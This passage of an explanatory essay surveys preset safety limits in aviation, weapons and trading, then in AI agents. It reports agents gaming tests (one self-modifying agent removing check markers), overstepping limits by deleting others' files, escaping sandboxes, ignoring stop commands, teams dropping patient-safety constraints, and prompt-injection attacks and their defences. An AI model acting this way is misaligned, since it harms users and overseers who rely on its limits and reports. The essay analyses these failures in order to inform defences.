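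Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) reports an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents among the latest generation of airliners with such protections. The figure comes from the manufacturer, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in other ways, so the protections probably do not account for the whole reduction. They are still a good example of a preset limit that works. Engineers know which angles and speeds are dangerous, sensors measure them many times a second, and the limit applies to the state of the aircraft, whatever series of movements led to it.

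The protections depend on the sensors. Airbus designed the protections to survive any single failure, but several failures can disable some or all of them. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airspeed shown on one display fell from about 275 knots to 60 within moments. The flight control system reacted as its designers intended, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections (*alternate law*).

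The pilot at the controls then raised the nose steeply. In normal law the computers would have kept the wing below its stalling angle, but in alternate law the aircraft could only sound a warning. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law. It stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators, who listed "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes.

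A second preset rule made the stall warning misleading. When all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. The rule prevents false alarms when there is too little airflow for a reliable reading. But the measured speeds fell that low deep in the stall, so the warning could stop when the danger was greatest, and return when the pilot lowered the nose and the readings became valid again.

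If Airbus had left all the protections on, a computer acting on a false speed reading might have put the aircraft in danger. Switching them off was reasonable, but it gave the crew the hardest task without warning, at night and in turbulence. Bainbridge had described this kind of handover 26 years earlier.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only if the measured angle of attack and the measured force on the aircraft were both high.

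During test flights in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, where the stabiliser has less effect. It raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees, and dropped the condition about force. A single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the regulator any certification documents detailing the change. The regulator's test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

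The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation. If the pilots used their trim switches to move the stabiliser back, MCAS stopped, waited five seconds and moved it again if the sensor still showed a high angle. If the pilots undid only 1.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would end up one degree further out after every round and would be close to the end of its travel after four rounds, although MCAS had never exceeded its limit.

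On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS, an automated flight control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 false readings set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

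Boeing had considered repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because it assumed the pilots would fully undo each movement before the next. The software therefore had no cap on the total movement and depended on the two pilots to limit it, while they were also dealing with several other alarms. Their task would have been easier if they had known the system existed, but Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

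American regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS in three ways. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column. The last two changes replace a limit on each action with a limit on the total effect.

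### Weapons: a box drawn before launch

Some weapons choose their own targets after launch. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area, searches for air-defence radar signals and dives into a radar it detects, without anyone approving that particular target. People control the attack mainly by deciding beforehand where the weapon may search, for how long and for what kind of target.

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires some of these limits. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match their intentions, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense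 can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In 2023 a UN expert group reached a non-binding consensus that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter rules that would bar these weapons from targeting people and allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians.

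A time limit matters because a commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date. Suppose the area is free of civilians at launch, but civilian lorries pass through at random, four an hour on average. The chance that at least one enters is about 86% in half an hour and 18% in three minutes. The shorter limit makes it much more likely that the commander's decision still fits the facts when the weapon strikes, but a lorry could still enter within the three minutes and be hit.

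Critics such as Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign object that this leaves the decisive choices to the machine, which selects the object, place and moment of attack within its preset limits. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, but a radar beside a hospital sends out the same signals as one in a desert. The critics also note that the American directive does not say what level of judgment is "appropriate". The American government replies that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that commanders make the legal judgment when they decide to use the weapon. That answer is convincing for a three-minute search of empty sea, but less so as the area and time grow, and neither the directive nor the UN group's report sets a maximum for either.

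The target type is the weakest of these limits, because the machine has to recognise it. A clock or a map can enforce a limit on time or area fairly reliably, but a limit on target type depends on how well the target was described in advance. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The criteria for such missiles, written years before, were very broad because they covered the many kinds in use around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew had to approve the launch, but they had little time and relied on the classification.

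### From fixed programs to AI agents

Some of this experience applies directly to AI. The market access rule applies to an order regardless of who or what produced it, so an AI agent that trades through a broker is subject to the same cap on total exposure as a person. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter in which eight members of Congress asked the SEC how it oversees brokers that already let customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts. Some of these brokers disclose that they may not supervise or audit the agents.

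The lawmakers also worried that many agents built on similar models might make the same trades at once. If 100,000 customers have agents that may each sell $10,000 of shares, together they can sell $1 billion within minutes without any of them exceeding its cap. Like the 2.5-degree limit on each MCAS activation, a cap on each customer doesn't limit the total. A cap on each broker's total trades would help, but agents at different brokers could still act alike, and only something like the price bands would cover them all.

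Caps also do not correct a badly chosen goal. Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* reports FINRA's warning that poorly designed objectives may lead agents to act against the interests of investors or the market. A trading agent could slowly lose a customer's savings through unsuitable investments while keeping every order within the permitted total.

A short list of quantities, such as speed, pitch and bank, describes most of the ways an airliner can get out of control, and the list does not change from one flight to the next. Few users of AI agents have such a list. The record from trading, aircraft and weapons supports preset limits where an AI system acts through one channel and the harm depends on one measurable quantity, such as money spent or the force of a robot's arm. An agent that writes emails, changes software and negotiates with suppliers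 has no comparable list, because no sensor can detect harms such as a damaged reputation or a misleading promise.

The older machines also did not try to get around their limits. Power Peg sent the same kind of order millions of times, and if Knight's account limit had blocked one, the program would not have tried another account. An agent with a task to finish may try one. If it cannot buy more of a share, it might buy options that carry the same risk, and a cap that counts only shares would miss them. Schneider's warning about finding every route applies here too, because the agent may find a route before the people setting the limits do.

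## Tests and incidents: preset limits on AI agents

Engineers restrain AI agents in five main ways. An operating system or a cloud provider can confine the agent to an isolated computing environment. A separate program can check each action against a list of permissions. Another program can keep the user's instructions apart from text that strangers wrote. A person can approve the agent's plan before it starts. A developer can train the model to stop and ask on its own.

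Suppose an employee tells an agent to book the trip described in an email from a conference organiser. The agent has to read the email, find a flight and a hotel, and pay for both. It may come across a *prompt injection*, text that somebody has planted to mislead it, such as an instruction on the hotel's website to send the employee's inbox to an outside address.

### Sandboxes, permissions and labels

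An agent in an isolated environment, or *sandbox*, can reach only the files and connections that somebody has allowed. For the trip, the sandbox might contain the organiser's email and a browser that opens only the hotel's site and two airlines' sites. The agent can't leak the rest of the inbox because it has no access to it. But it needs some outside connection to book anything, and each connection could leak data. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox permits outgoing email, and a misled agent can use it to send confidential data in a plausible message. Sandboxes also take work to maintain because somebody has to configure each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. An employee who also wants a train ticket must first change the sandbox.

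Permission rules can be more precise. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a monitor between the agent and the software tools it uses to search mail, make payments or send messages. A rule might allow the agent to book a flight, but only to Lisbon and for at most €400. The monitor blocks any action the rules don't allow. A language model writes the first rules from the employee's request alone, which allow only a search for the organiser's email. Once the agent has read the email, the model proposes new rules that also allow the tools for finding and booking flights and rooms.

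An attacker also wants new permissions, so Progent checks every change to the rules. If *A*(*P*) is the set of actions that the current rules allow and *A*(*P*′) the set under the proposed rules, a change takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it adds nothing. Any other change needs approval. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison, so an attacker who fools the language model still can't widen the permissions unnoticed. The employee would approve the booking tools and, if the hotel's website led the model to propose sending email to a stranger, could refuse.

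CaMeL, another system, uses two language models to separate instructions from data. One receives only the employee's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the email and the websites and fills in details such as dates, but it cannot use tools. The planted line therefore never reaches the model that writes the plan. CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels before every action. A rule could let the agent send a passport number to an airline that the employee named, but not to an address that came from a website.

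This separation works less well for vague requests. A model can plan how to "book the trip in this email" without reading the email, but it can't plan how to "do whatever this email asks". Neither system can detect a plausible lie. If a forged email names the wrong hotel, the agent may book it without breaking a rule.

### How well the permission systems work

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, office work, workplace messaging and travel. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% with no defence to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many useful tasks, with at most a marginal loss for some models.

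These results assume a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes to the rules were expansions, so the reviewer had little to decide. But somebody testing a defence probably reads each request more carefully than an employee in a hurry. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without already knowing which tools to trust.

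The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Better models therefore leave fewer attacks for the rules to stop, but the rules still stopped over 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than three simpler defences, which remove unneeded tools, mark outside text as untrusted, or repeat the user's request after that text. It describes the loss of useful work as "comparatively modest". *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, because some of Python's flexible features remain and prevent strong guarantees about where information can go. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

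*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent. Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write, and it covers only the agent's use of tools. If an injection makes the agent tell the employee that every cheap hotel is full, the agent breaks no rule. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent does not address such attacks.

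Both systems were built to defend against outsiders who mislead an obedient agent. Their checks can also stop an agent that oversteps on its own, because they apply to the action regardless of the reason for it. As with Moon and Varshney's verified framework, this works only if every action goes through the checks and no rule lets the agent run whatever code it writes.

### How often people say no

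Progent leaves the hardest decisions to whoever approves expansions of an agent's permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of its requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automatic check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals also show how often the two agreed:

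| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone missed 116 commands. Adding the testers would have reduced that to 110, so they were almost useless even as a second line of defence. They also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

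The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better with their own files. Anthropic also sells the product and has an interest in the result. The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

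In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual subscribers and small teams. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission requests switched off. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check submitted about 25% more code changes, which gives firms a reason to drop manual approval whatever the effect on safety. The check is a preset limit, but it relies on judgement and makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks to get past it, and 7% still succeeded after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

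Approval steps may work better when they are rare and ask about something a person can judge. An employee who has to approve 40 clicks is likely to approve most of them without checking, a form of automation bias. The same employee has a good chance of noticing a wrong date in a single itinerary that shows the dates, price and refund terms. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, though many of those users may have wanted something different, and nobody tested whether they would notice a dangerous plan. An approved plan protects the employee only if the agent follows it. A system like Progent could enforce the plan by turning the chosen flight, hotel and price into permission rules.

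### Asking before it acts

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes a stricter kind of approval in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He expects AI to outperform people at nearly every job and sees strong economic incentives to let it run companies, and perhaps armies and governments. He would train capable models to ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. When booking the trip, the agent might check that the employee knows the fare is non-refundable before it pays.

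The quiz directly addresses the habit of clicking "approve". But it tests whether the person understood the explanation, which may leave out what matters most. The proposal is also slow by design, and Schulman, who calls it deeply flawed, expects a lot of pressure to abandon it for that reason. He worries more that regulators would use such a requirement to protect jobs, as he says happened with conductors on the New York subway. He thinks developers can start now, because asking before spending money or sharing a password would already help against fraud.

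The model enforces this limit on itself, so the limit depends on how well training has worked, which varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

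The error ranges are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance, so a firm that switches to a cheaper model may weaken a limit without changing any of its settings. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

An agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if the tasks are independent (1 − 0.992^100). This is a reason to combine training with limits outside the model. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, 19% of prompt injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no other safeguards, and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review. For the latest Claude models, the rates were 0.09% without safeguards and zero with Anthropic's check. In this test, Claude's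 resistance came mostly from training, while GPT-5.6 Sol depended much more on the outside check.

### When agents work in teams

A model that keeps its limits when working alone may not do so in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Even treating only 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

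A team of one manager and eight programmers favoured savings much more than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, it was only about one point lower. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of all the models, about three points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

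Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each agent kept to its own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem if they did. Across the models, the single agent led by an average of 24 points, which fell to four once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

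Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it. In the trip example, if one agent books the flight and another the hotel, a third should be responsible for checking that the dates match. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, also found that agents working on narrow parts of a problem dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole. The gaps may be smaller in other work, because both studies tested situations in which safety conflicted with business goals. They may also differ for other models, because Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models.

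Agents can also learn from one another to break limits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. Cheating may therefore spread even when a check blocks the first attempt, if other agents can see that attempt. A firm could try to prevent this by removing rejected work from the shared record.

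### Is ordinary engineering enough?

The journalist Timothy Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that companies can control agents with methods they already use for employees and software. He wrote the article before the incidents of 2026. Lee accepts that approving every step does not work. When he tried it with Claude Code, he often did not understand the requests and ended up giving blanket permission for many commands. He favors *least privilege* instead, which means giving each worker access only to what the job requires. This is easier with agents than with people, because a company can create a separate copy for each task, put it in its own sandbox and delete it if the work is poor.

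For work that leaves the sandbox, Lee points to the safeguards that software companies use against human mistakes. They test new code, have an experienced programmer review it, release it to a few users first and keep the old version so they can restore it. For other important decisions, too, someone writes a proposal and others criticise it before anyone acts. Lee doubts that competition will force firms to drop the review. If a factory takes a year to build, spending a week reviewing the blueprint adds little delay, even if an AI drew it in five minutes. Banks and hospitals already accept slow procedures because a serious mistake would be worse for them than the delay.

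The argument is convincing for factories and for many decisions in cautious industries. It is weaker for work that is both proposed and carried out on computers, where review may take up most of the time. A business trip falls in between, since an employee has a minute to check the itinerary but not an hour to check every step.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded their intended limits in several incidents. People disagree about what to blame. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the conditions OpenAI created and the decisions its managers made. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, who largely see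 the incidents as a crisis in training models to behave as intended.

Different limits failed in different ways. In the best-known incident, in July, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but the isolation was insufficient. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, says that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start and should have made another each time the agents gained a new ability or tool during the run. The goal was also poorly specified, since *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) describes a gap between what the designers intended and what they rewarded. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos of New York University says that models pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. If he is right, a limit inside the model was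 missing too.

In February, a limit failed for a simpler reason. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had given an email agent safety instructions, but the agent lost them when it compressed its memory to make room for more of her inbox. According to Gadget Review's *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A permission rule in a separate program would have survived the compression because the agent would not have had to remember it.

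Most of these failures fit Lee's view that some organisations will supervise their agents badly and learn by trial and error. But he also wrote that with a sandbox in place, "you don't need to closely monitor the agent's actions", and the July incident is strong evidence against that. The company whose systems the agents entered noticed first, and OpenAI took several more days to realise that its models were responsible, according to *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, published in Lee's own newsletter, Understanding AI. The harm also fell on an outside company. Lee expects firms to weigh costs and benefits, but that calculation leaves out damage they don't have to pay for.

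One boundary did hold in July. The models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, so the company could still shut them down. This is weak evidence that the boundary was strong, unless the agents tried to cross it.

Nobody can calculate from these incidents how often preset limits fail, because runs that stay within their limits rarely make the news. The same problem affects Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 public complaints about agents. Users described destructive actions in 17.2% of them, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of the cases severe. The complaints are unverified, and the number of uneventful runs is unknown. They do show that agents also cause trouble outside AI laboratories.

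The record is therefore strong evidence against relying on one limit that engineers set at the start and do not monitor. It is much weaker evidence against narrow permissions, which did well in tests and which an agent can't get around by persuasion. But a reader of Lee's article objected that a sandbox works only until an agent can break out of it, and human approval works only until an agent can persuade people to accept a bad plan. Lee would presumably reply that he does not believe in superintelligence, but the objection does not require it, because an agent may need only one overlooked flaw to get past a limit. How long a limit stays adequate therefore depends on how quickly agents improve.

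## Can AI raise its own abilities? Models, experiments and company data

The third claim is that AI cannot independently expand its own cognitive capacity. If so, agents would become more capable only when engineers chose to upgrade them, and a firm could review its limits before each upgrade. The claim is true under some meanings of "independently" and "capacity" and false under others.

An AI system might improve without human labour, without permission from the people responsible for it, or without new resources, using only the computers and data it already has. Any of these can happen without the others. A company that tells its agents to design the next model has given permission, even if the agents do all the work. An agent that breaks into a cloud account to run extra copies of itself lacks permission but uses additional computers.

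Capacity can grow in at least five ways. One is to change a model's *weights*, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine how it behaves.

| Route | Preset limit that could close it | Main weakness of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per task | A shared budget of computing time | Better software gets more out of the same budget |
| Better tools and memory | Read-only files, and a memory wiped after each task | Many agents have to write programs to do their job |
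| Retraining | No access to the weights or the training machines | People may train the model on its own output anyway |
| Designing successors | A person's approval for every training run | That person must judge designs they did not make |
| Gaining hardware | A spending cap and an isolated network | The isolation may have flaws |

Preset limits work best on computing time, weights and hardware, because engineers can meter the first and lock up the other two. It is harder to limit an AI's work on tools and successors, because that work looks like any other. A software company, for example, can't forbid its coding agent to write useful programs without losing its reason to keep the agent.

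Limiting work on one model can also shift effort to others. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to training experiments with Astra fell by 59.2% in the following week. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

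### Good's argument and the objections to it

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI could raise its own abilities in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

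The definition implies the first steps but not the explosion. A machine could be a better designer than any person and still need ten years to make its successor 1% better. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new one may take more work. Ideas also need testing on computers, and thinking faster does not produce more computers. If experiments that can't be sped up take 30% of a research project's time, the speed-up formula for partly automated work shows that even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 3.3 times as fast.

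Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and deny that Good's machine could exist. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that people and their surroundings are complex systems that mathematics can describe only in part. They conclude that general machine intelligence would need a model that nobody can obtain.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument relies on *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth, so someone who keeps playing typically loses about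 5% a round. Machine learning assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that this never holds for human affairs, so good results in training don't guarantee good performance later.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee a system will cope with a future that differs from its past, but it can work without one. People face the same problem, and Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, accept that a physical brain manages it. They reply that nobody could measure a brain well enough to model it, but a machine might reach similar results by other means. They also criticise the tests that developers use as evidence of general ability, but concede that flaws in those tests do not prove their thesis.

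AI may not need general intelligence to raise its own abilities. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call language models very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output.

### A model of the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express diminishing returns as a single number, *r*. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Then *r* is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Software quality has doubled when the same computers can do twice as much research per day.

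To double software quality once, the research total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is below 1, this factor is above 1 and progress slows down. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

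| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 8 months |

At *r* = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 27 months. That is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the acceleration first. Any given computer must have a best possible program, and *r* would probably fall as researchers approached it.

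Nobody can measure *r* directly, because AI has never done all the research. Researchers estimate it from past research, for example by comparing how much image-recognition software improved with how much work went into it. In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. The table's top and bottom rows use the ends of that range. The middle value suggests acceleration, but the range is far too wide to show whether an explosion would follow.

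The model also leaves out experiments. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and on computing power for experiments, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With hardware fixed, doubling the thinking multiplies research effort by only about 1.41, and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.2 the factor becomes 1.26, so progress slows instead of speeding up. Progress would accelerate only if *r* exceeded 2. This may be too pessimistic, because better software also lets the same computers run more experiments.

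The dispute is largely about how well more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from the spending of four leading AI developers. In one version of their analysis, researchers and computing power were good substitutes, which makes an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware plausible. In another version, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could hardly replace each other, which makes such an explosion very unlikely.

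### Systems that change themselves

Researchers already run small loops of self-improvement in laboratories. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own program. In each round, the system picks one agent from an archive, gives it records of problems it failed to solve, and has it propose and write a change to its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that work go into the archive even if they are not the best so far, because a later improvement may build on them.

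Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent gave itself more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and began to produce several solutions and choose among them. The researchers supplied the test problems, the procedure for choosing agents, the sandbox and the language model, which stayed the same throughout. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

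SWE-bench has known faults. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI stopped reporting results on a widely used version in February 2026. Its staff had checked 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and found that leading models could reproduce some answers from memory. But memorised answers are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the agent was already using the same language model when it scored 20% at the start. The improved agent also beat the original when the researchers gave both a different language model.

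In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for. An agent that can edit its own program can therefore defeat any check inside it, so the check has to be somewhere the agent cannot access.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini language models to improve programs, and it slightly sped up the training of those models' successors. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One change sped up a calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. Another improved the scheduling of jobs in data centres and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. People chose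 the problems, wrote the tests and decided which results to use. The savings are valuable at Google's scale, but ten successive 1% savings would shorten training by less than 10%.

Other researchers have let models change their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and train on them. The team rewarded the model if this training improved its answers to questions about the passage, which it could no longer see. After two rounds, it answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. The researchers supplied the passages, the questions and the correct answers. The Absolute Zero Reasoner (2025), from Tsinghua University and others, used no prepared exercises. It invented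 and solved programming puzzles, and ordinary software ran the code to check the answers. It still started from a model that people had trained on human writing.

Two systems from 2026 took these ideas further. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes agents that can also rewrite the procedure they use to propose improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not. The system gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and some of these changes helped with new kinds of task. People still supplied the language model and the scoring. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model improves. In about two days it tried some 700 changes. About 20 helped, and together they cut the time needed to train a model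 as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

These results contradict Samuel's view that a machine can do only what people have shown it how to do, because nobody wrote or suggested the individual changes. But all these systems rely on a score or reward that a computer can calculate, and people decided what to score. Code is easy to score for speed, but the choice of which research question to pursue is much harder to score.

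### OpenAI's automated research

AI companies run much larger loops that involve many more people. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's staff still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

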